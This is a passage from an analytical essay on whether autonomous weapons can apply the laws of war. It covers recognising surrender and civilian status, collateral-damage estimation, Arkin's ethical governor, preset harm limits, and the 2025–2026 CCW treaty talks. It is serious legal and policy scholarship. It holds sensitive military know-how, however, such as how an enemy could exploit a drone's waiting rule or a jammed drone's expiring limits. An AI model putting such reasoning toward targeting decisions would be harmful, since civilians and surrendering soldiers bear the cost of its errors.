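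The objection applies more to some facts in the table than to others. Unconsciousness is a physical state, but surrender is an attempt to communicate an intention, and the ICRC notes that no single method of surrendering is legally agreed. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands can also look much like one about to shoulder a weapon.

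An object's purpose depends on plans the enemy is trying to hide. Belligerent nexus is a mixed case. It concerns what an act is designed to do, so a reluctant helper can meet it, but the helper's knowledge still matters. If fighters hide a bomb in a truck and tell the driver the load is flour, lawyers would not normally say the driver is taking part in hostilities.

Steinberg's notation can store "the driver believes that the load is flour" with a probability attached, so the format is adequate, but evidence for that probability is hard to find. Steinberg writes of sources that may have their own agendas that "Allegiance is a matter of estimation". The allegiance of the people a drone observes must also be estimated, and they usually have less contact with its operators than even an unreliable informant does.

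### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin's main reply is that soldiers misjudge people too, so a machine only needs to do better than soldiers do. This is a reasonable standard for a designer, and it doesn't require a machine to judge intentions perfectly.

The comparison has to cover each fact separately, though. Suppose, in an invented example, that soldiers encounter 500 civilians and 20 enemies who are surrendering, and wrongly attack 25 of the civilians and four of the surrendering enemies. A machine that recognises civilians well but has no category for surrender attacks five civilians and all 20 surrendering enemies. It makes 25 mistakes to the soldiers' 29, but it kills everyone who tries to surrender. The ICRC warns that using weapons with this defect, especially in swarms, may violate the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

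*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, which answers critics including Sharkey and Guarini and Bello, questions the comparison for another reason. Reliability depends on the task, the place and the user, so a machine has no single score to compare with a soldier's. A rifle that works well in a forest may jam in a sandy desert, and a trained marine will keep it working better than a novice would. The article therefore recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones. That test is fairer, but running it for the facts in the table requires knowing who was really a fighter or trying to surrender.

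Arkin's argument that a robot can wait before firing is stronger for some facts than for others. If the soldier with raised hands keeps them up for 30 seconds, he is much more likely to be surrendering. The same wait would add little evidence about whether the man by the truck has a combat function. Soldiers could also exploit the wait by raising their hands whenever a drone appeared and picking up their rifles when it left. The law forbids using a false surrender to kill or capture an enemy, but a commander who keeps losing targets this way will be tempted to shorten the wait.

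### Limiting the targets to ships, radars and missiles

A designer can avoid most of the table by building weapons that attack only certain kinds of military equipment. Most existing autonomous weapons work this way. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an earlier version of the same position paper, describes how sensor data triggers them by matching a "target profile", such as the shape, radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use them against missiles, radars and warships. Most operate only where there are no civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them.

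These targets are military objectives by nature, so their status rarely depends on how they are being used. They are also easier to recognise. In the ICRC's examples, a weapon that searches for the sonar signature and shape of a military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that searches for utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers may well attack similar trucks carrying fleeing families.

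This is the strongest of the replies, but it works only if the predicate in the software matches the legal category. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes anti-radiation missiles that generally home in on the strongest radio source in front of them and can't tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. The article attributes the error to the user who fires such a missile in the wrong place, since the missile does what its designers intended. That is fair, but the user then has to know what else is transmitting nearby, because the missile's narrow predicate doesn't take context into account.

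Equipment also has people in it, and a profile that fits a tank will still fit when the crew climbs out to surrender. The same difficulty affects the article's own example, in which autonomous drones clear an enemy trench within strict limits of time and place. It argues that soldiers may shell a purely military position without making a new judgement for each shell, so the drones arguably need none either. Being in the trench is good evidence of belonging to the enemy's army, but the wounded and the surrendering are in the trench too. Gunners several kilometres away can't see a man with his hands up, whereas a drone that picks out individuals can, so software that has no way to spare him is harder to excuse.

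Armies can also clear civilians from an area and then let the weapon treat anyone who remains as a target, including a family that missed the warning. Article 36 objects that people in such a zone would in effect have to show that they are not targets, although the law puts that burden on the attacker.

### Models that read context

Current models make the older objections partly out of date. The ICRC argues that judgements about a person's status cannot be reduced to "mathematical formulae or numerical values" in a target profile. This is a good argument against a hand-written profile, but a weaker one against a model that interprets reports and images using background knowledge, because nobody has to write down the formula. Guarini and Bello's worry that anything may be relevant also applies less to such a model than to a program with a fixed list of features.

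Better models should help most where the evidence is already in view, as with a gesture of surrender or a soldier crawling away from a rifle. They should help least with group membership and belligerent nexus, where the important evidence is often elsewhere. Given only the video of the man beside the truck, a better model may describe him more accurately and indicate that the video doesn't show whose side he is on. That would be useful, since the presumption of civilian status depends on recognising doubt, but it would not identify any fighters.

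Some developers are sceptical too. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said this in early 2026 and models have improved a good deal since, so it is weak evidence about the newest ones. A test on recorded surrenders, including some that the enemy faked, would be better evidence.

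A model that interprets context also creates a legal difficulty that a simple profile avoids. The ICRC holds that an attack is indiscriminate if its user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do. A commander can understand "attack anything with this sonar signature", but it is harder to predict how a large model will interpret a gesture it has never seen. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* replies that assault dogs and human soldiers are opaque too, and that armies still find them reliable. This reply is sound as far as reliability goes, but armies have long experience of how soldiers and dogs fail, while a model may fail the same way in every drone that carries it.

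### The positions of the Red Cross and of states

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly and limits the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ban would remove most of the table's questions about people, and the limit would remove the questions about use and purpose. The two proposals depend on each other. Under the ban alone, a drone could still attack pickup trucks and kill the people beside them.

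States have discussed such rules for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which they decide by consensus. Their draft at the end of 2025 was the *Rolling text* (2025) of a group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS. It forbade attacks on civilians by autonomous weapons, which repeats the rule of distinction without making the facts the rule depends on any easier to establish. It also called on states to restrict the weapons to "military objects", but it did not ban targeting people. Some participants asked for such a ban at a consultation in January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

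By the summer the draft had become weaker on this point. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the draft no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. It proposed restoring the limit and adding a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording follows the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and a machine's designers could apply it without deciding who is a civilian. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) also complained that states had not dealt with anti-personnel weapons.

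In August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. The ICRC argues that a ban would work best if adopted before armies develop such weapons.

Reuters (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules and say existing law is enough. At that month's session, the American delegation also rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella. Existing law already forbids attacking a surrendering soldier. The disagreement is about whether a general duty to obey the law is enough when the person who switches on the weapon can't know whom it will strike.

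The experts finished their work in September with a report that Human Rights Watch (2026) called "significantly watered down", although a record number of states now supported negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count midway through the treaty's review conference in November. The conference still ended without a mandate to negotiate. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" until both were removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), and left open whether it would be binding.

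The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the outcome. On 3 December it returned to the narrower question in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

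## Does the picture contain what proportionality requires?

A weapon that attacks only tanks, radars and missiles avoids most of the hard questions about people, but a tank can stand beside an apartment building. Attacking the tank is then lawful only if the attack is also proportionate. To check that, someone has to estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, and judge whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage.

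The two estimates would naturally belong to impact assessment (level 3), since both are predictions. Steinberg summarises its subject as "Outcomes & Costs". Software can predict an outcome from models of weapons and people, but it can't count the outcome as a cost until someone has decided what matters and how much.

### Who is near the target

Estimating the harm from the explosion itself is the easiest part to automate, because armies already do it with tables and formulas. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out American policy. A manual released by the US Department of Defense divides the estimate into five stages, ending with a casualty analysis that uses a population density table. Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013) lists the main inputs: the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the materials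 of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside. Schmitt, a legal scholar, expects a machine to make the estimate about as reliably as the existing method.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

> expected deaths = the sum, over all places, of (people there) × (chance that the weapon kills a person there)

Engineers can use a test range to study how likely an attack is to kill each person nearby, but the number of people there changes by the hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school near the target has 200 pupils inside at 10:00, and that each has a 5% chance of dying in the attack. The expected number of deaths is 10. At 22:00 the density table lists the school as empty, so the software calculates zero expected deaths. If 60 people who have lost their homes now sleep in the classrooms, the correct figure is 3, but the software can calculate that only if someone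 has reported that they are there.

Live tracking doesn't fill this gap. Military sensors mostly follow what a staff wants tracked, and a family in a cellar produces no track. If 50 people are usually near a target and 40 of them are indoors at this hour, a camera that shows empty streets rules out only the other ten. Unless there is evidence that the residents have left, the estimate is still about 40 people, even if the display shows no civilians. The display may show the fewest civilians in the middle of a battle. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports that about 20 legal and military experts who met in Quebec in 2016 noted that civilians are usually invisible during firefights in towns because they take cover behind walls.

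Schmitt applies the presumption of civilian status to this calculation too, so the weapon must count harm to anyone it detects but can't satisfactorily identify as a lawful target. The presumption doesn't help people the weapon hasn't detected, so a designer needs a default number of people for each type of building and time of day, which the software can use wherever nobody has searched recently.

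The Pentagon has recognised that it needs better data on civilians. NTD's *Pentagon Publishes New Guidance to Limit Civilian War Casualties* quotes an instruction to improve awareness of "civilian population density, demographics, and dynamics" and of what civilian objects are for.

Better inputs would not show whether the estimates are accurate. According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*, studies in 2010 and 2018 called for validating the American tools against real strikes. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the second study, told Defense Daily that predicted and actual harm differ. Marc Garlasco of the Dutch organisation PAX said that in more than 20 years of work on the subject, the Pentagon had not reconciled the two.

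This matters legally because proportionality depends on the harm that an attacker could reasonably expect. In Schmitt's example, an attacker who reasonably expects five deaths and causes fifteen has not broken the rule if five would not have been excessive. But one of the experts in Quebec said that attackers should revise their expectations when earlier attacks have turned out differently than expected. If the software predicts five deaths and the strikes regularly cause fifteen, its users can't reasonably go on expecting five. Someone has to count the actual deaths for users to notice the pattern.

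### Harm after the explosion

*Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) points out that military operations in densely populated areas also damage the infrastructure that provides essential services. The Quebec experts discussed a power station that supplies an enemy command post, a hospital and a drinking-water plant. They generally agreed that an attacker must consider how a power cut would affect the hospital and the water supply.

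An ontology could help by recording that the station supplies the hospital, so that software can follow the connection from the target to the patients. Predicting what happens to them is harder. Suppose the hospital's generators have fuel for a week, and there is a 30% chance that the power stays off longer. If it does, there is a 50% chance that no more fuel arrives, in which case ten patients will die. The expected number of deaths is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10, or 1.5, whereas a calculation that covers only the blast gives zero.

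Those percentages depend on people's decisions, such as whether the enemy sends a repair crew or whether a fuel driver risks the journey. Level 3 software would have to rely on the weak models of human behaviour that make situation assessment difficult. The Quebec experts warned against ignoring harm merely because nobody can estimate it precisely. A designer who leaves out the 1.5 deaths because the percentages are rough is in effect using zero, which is a worse estimate.

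Experts also disagree about how far to follow an attack's consequences. One described how sinking ships in the Strait of Hormuz could raise oil prices, force poor countries to cut bread subsidies and eventually cause deaths from malnutrition, but thought a commander needn't consider deaths so remote. A few experts would count only short-term effects, while several others would count any foreseeable effect, however late. A programmer has to pick one of these limits, and the choice may decide whether an attack on a power station counts as proportionate.

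### What the attack is for

Military advantage is harder to estimate than harm because it depends on more than the target. The Quebec experts agreed that the same attack can offer different advantages depending on each side's strategy, the plan the attack belongs to and the commander's intent. Schmitt explains that destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops offers more advantage than destroying one far from the front, and that destroying a command post offers more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat.

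In 1944 the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields around Calais, mainly to make the Germans expect an invasion there instead of in Normandy. Software could not have identified this advantage even from perfect data about one of those bridges. It would also have needed the deception plan, which a military staff has good reason to keep out of a weapon that the enemy might capture.

The military advantage of an attack also depends on what the enemy would do without it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an enemy brigade will cross a certain bridge tonight; otherwise it will use a ford. Destroying the bridge delays the brigade by 48 hours if it planned to use the bridge and not at all if it planned to use the ford, so the expected delay is about 29 hours. If the chance of using the bridge is only 20%, the expected delay is about 10 hours. Once the bridge is destroyed, nobody can observe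 whether the brigade would have crossed it. Captured orders may give some indication, but testers will seldom have the true answers they need to score such forecasts.

Command systems could hold part of the information needed to judge proportionality. A staff could add reasons to the planned tasks and target priorities in JC3IEDM, for example that destroying a bridge is meant to delay a brigade, and that the delay is meant to protect a river crossing. Software could then work out the purpose of the attack and detect if the crossing was cancelled, but it still couldn't calculate the military value of delaying the brigade by a day.

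Target priorities don't supply that value, because they also reflect timing. A staff may rank a convoy that is about to leave above a headquarters that will still be there tomorrow, even if destroying the headquarters would matter far more.

A language model could read the whole operation order and propose a value for the military advantage, but current tests don't necessarily measure this ability. In a sample question from *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a military benchmark for language models, an attack will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and intelligence rates the advantage as "significant". The correct answer states the rule that the attack may proceed only if the harm isn't excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without estimating the harm or the advantage, or deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

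*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulation in which a human operator and an AI system assess an operation together for an hour. They weigh the advantage of suppressing an enemy network against civilians' loss of fibre-optic service. But the model calculates the advantage partly from how much authority the team has delegated, even though taking authority away from an AI system doesn't make the enemy network a less valuable target. The calculated advantage becomes negative during the run.

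### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

Arkin's ethical governor is a good test case because its designers published the numbers behind its proportionality check. In their second simulated scenario, a drone finds a small enemy convoy between a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. None of the prohibitions applies, and the mission's orders require attacks on convoys, so the governor then calculates the harm.

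It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for a release position that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition. Among the positions it finds, it picks the one with the least "carnage", an estimate based on damage to buildings and on casualties. Then it looks up whether that much harm is acceptable for a target with this level of military necessity:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
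|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon. In this case it finds a position from which a 500-pound bomb would not damage the hospital or the apartments. The people in the taxi may die, but the necessity score is 2 and the governor allows the attack.

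| Input or result | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Military necessity | 2 out of 5 | The designers, because the area had no known high-priority targets |
| Harm allowed at that score | Low | The designers' table |
| Chance that the bomb destroys the convoy | 90% | The designers' weapon data |
| Radius for damage to buildings | 500 feet (about 150 m) | The designers' weapon data |
| Radius for civilian casualties | 2,000 feet (about 610 m) | The designers' weapon data |
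| Positions of the convoy, buildings and taxi | Within a simulated kill zone | The simulated scenario |
| Release position and expected harm | Both buildings undamaged, taxi at risk | Calculated by the governor |

The governor therefore calculates the harm, but people supplied the necessity score and the limit. The designers call the weapon data and the table's values hypothetical. A real army would have to replace all of them, and the governor has no method for finding the right necessity score. The designers themselves describe the necessity as "relatively low" when they introduce the missions and as "moderate" in the convoy case. An officer who translated "moderate" into a 3 would have allowed medium harm.

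The score can also determine which weapon the drone uses. In the designers' data, a Hellfire missile has a civilian casualty radius of only 20 feet (about 6 metres), so it would probably spare a taxi parked farther than that from the convoy, but it has only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. At a necessity of 1, assuming the order to attack convoys still applied, the table would rule out the bomb and the governor would try the missile. At 2, the table would allow the bomb and the governor would stop searching.

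The drone carries four Hellfires. If each missile's chance of success is independent of the others, firing all four gives a 59% chance of success, compared with 90% for the bomb. A commander would have to decide whether the difference justifies risking the people in the taxi. The governor doesn't weigh the difference against that risk, because its table gives the convoy the same necessity score for every weapon. Yet many of the Quebec experts held that the likelihood of success affects the advantage. On that view, an attack with a 20% chance of success offers less advantage than one with a 90% chance, and so justifies less harm.

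The bomb's two radii, a smaller one for damage to buildings and a larger one for civilian casualties, raise a further problem. The designers forbid positions from which the smaller circle would include the apartment building, but a building 300 metres away is outside that circle and well inside the larger one. Whether the governor counts the people on the building's balconies depends on whether someone has entered their presence into the system.

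### Is there a common measure?

Even with perfect estimates of harm and advantage, the governor would need a limit on how much harm a given advantage can justify, and critics doubt that anyone can calculate one. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It observed that proportionality often involves a comparison "between unlike quantities and values", and that nobody can easily weigh innocent lives against the capture of a military objective. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would be unlikely to assign the same relative values to the two.

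In symbols, if *h* is the expected harm and *a* the anticipated advantage, an attack is excessive when

> h > L(a)

where L is the greatest harm that an advantage of that size can justify. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, write that about all one can say in numerical terms is that the law tolerates more harm when the advantage is greater. So L rises with *a*, but nothing in the law fixes how high it is.

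The principle that a greater advantage justifies more harm is compatible with many versions of the governor's table. Suppose a designer keeps the table's five necessity scores and four grades of harm, and always permits attacks with no collateral damage. The designer also never permits a greater harm while forbidding a lesser one at the same score, and never lowers the limit on harm as necessity rises. Fifty-six tables meet these conditions, and 20 of them forbid the attack on the convoy. Some of the 56 are absurd, such as the one that permits high harm at every score, but the principle doesn't help anyone choose among the rest.

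Even *h* requires a comparison, because it combines deaths, injuries and damage to property. The Quebec experts agreed that a civilian life counts for more than civilian property, but disagreed about whether very serious property damage could ever outweigh a single death. Civilian harm and military advantage come closest to having a common measure when an attack is meant to stop an enemy attack on civilians, since both then involve lives. The experts noted that this still doesn't show how many lives an attacker may risk to save a given number.

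The objection shows that the limit rests on a value judgement, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. The tribunal's committee thought reasonable commanders would agree in many cases. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there knit socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even though a farmer is ploughing nearby. Close cases are harder. One of the Quebec experts described an attack that would kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, and felt that there was no straight answer.

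### Limits set in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that people can set the limit before launch, so the machine doesn't need to find it. A commander might decide that destroying one tank justifies at most X civilian deaths, and the weapon would hold its fire whenever the estimated deaths exceeded X. They suggest that one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity fighting. If the situation doesn't justify risking even one civilian for a tank, the commander should not use a weapon whose limit can't be changed.

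This is a good answer to the common-measure objection, because the machine only has to compare an expected number of deaths with a number that a person chose. It also resembles what armies already do. Some of the experts in Quebec confirmed that armed forces have long used matrices that rate harm and advantage as low, medium or high, or with numbers. Many of them found such tools very useful for supporting a commander's decision, but not for replacing it. But with an autonomous weapon, the commander decides before anyone knows which tank the weapon will find or who will be near it.

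Schmitt and Thurnher accept that, for the immediate future, people will still make the actual proportionality decisions by choosing where to launch the weapon, setting its limits and revising them by radio. They hold these people fully responsible for the result. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality* (2015), Rebecca Crootof likewise argues for regulating how armies use such weapons instead of treating them as unlawful in themselves. If armies rely on preset limits, the choice of those limits is one of the most important things to regulate.

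A limit for each tank also doesn't cap the total number of expected civilian deaths. If 30 drones may each destroy one tank in an attack expected to kill one civilian, every attack can meet the limit while the operation is expected to kill 30. Someone also has to decide whether that total is acceptable. A limit on the whole operation would help, but the drones would need working communications to share a running count.

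Schmitt and Thurnher would eventually let the weapon adjust its own limit on civilian harm within rules that people have written. The limit could rise if the weapon found a concentration of tanks, which are more dangerous together, or a tank heading towards the front. A drone can detect both conditions, but they are only rough signs of military advantage. A tank driving away from the front may be retreating or going round to attack from the side. If the software mistakenly opens three tracks for a single tank, the drone will register a concentration and allow more civilian deaths than it should.

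### When the advantage changes during a mission

Suppose a commander launches a drone at 06:00 with a limit of one expected civilian death per tank, because an enemy brigade is threatening a river crossing. At 07:00 the enemy jams the drone's radio. At 07:30 the last friendly troops finish crossing, so destroying a tank now brings much less military advantage. At 08:00 the drone finds a tank beside an occupied house, calculates one expected civilian death, and attacks because its limit hasn't changed.

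Headquarters knew by 07:30 that the old limit was out of date, but it couldn't update the drone. Schmitt and Thurnher's remedy, reprogramming the weapon while it searches for targets, doesn't work when the communications link is down. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that autonomous military systems may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. The duty to stop a disproportionate attack doesn't help here, because the only people who know the military advantage has fallen can't reach the drone.

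The drone could detect some changes itself. If a bus pulls up beside the tank, the drone's camera may show it, and the software can recalculate the harm. But the camera may show no change when the value of destroying the tank falls, because the tank looks the same after the crossing as before.

A designer could give the limit an expiry time, so that it drops to zero after, say, 30 minutes unless headquarters renews it. The jammed drone could then still attack a tank in a field if someone had good evidence that the field was empty, but it could not attack a tank beside an occupied house. But if the troops at the crossing come under heavy fire while the radio is jammed, the advantage of destroying a tank rises, and the expired limit may block a lawful attack that would have saved them.

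An enemy could exploit the rule by jamming the radio and parking its tanks beside houses. Commanders would therefore want a longer expiry time for a drone that protects troops than for one that hunts alone. Choosing that time is another proportionality decision, because it determines how long a drone may keep risking civilians for an advantage that may no longer exist.
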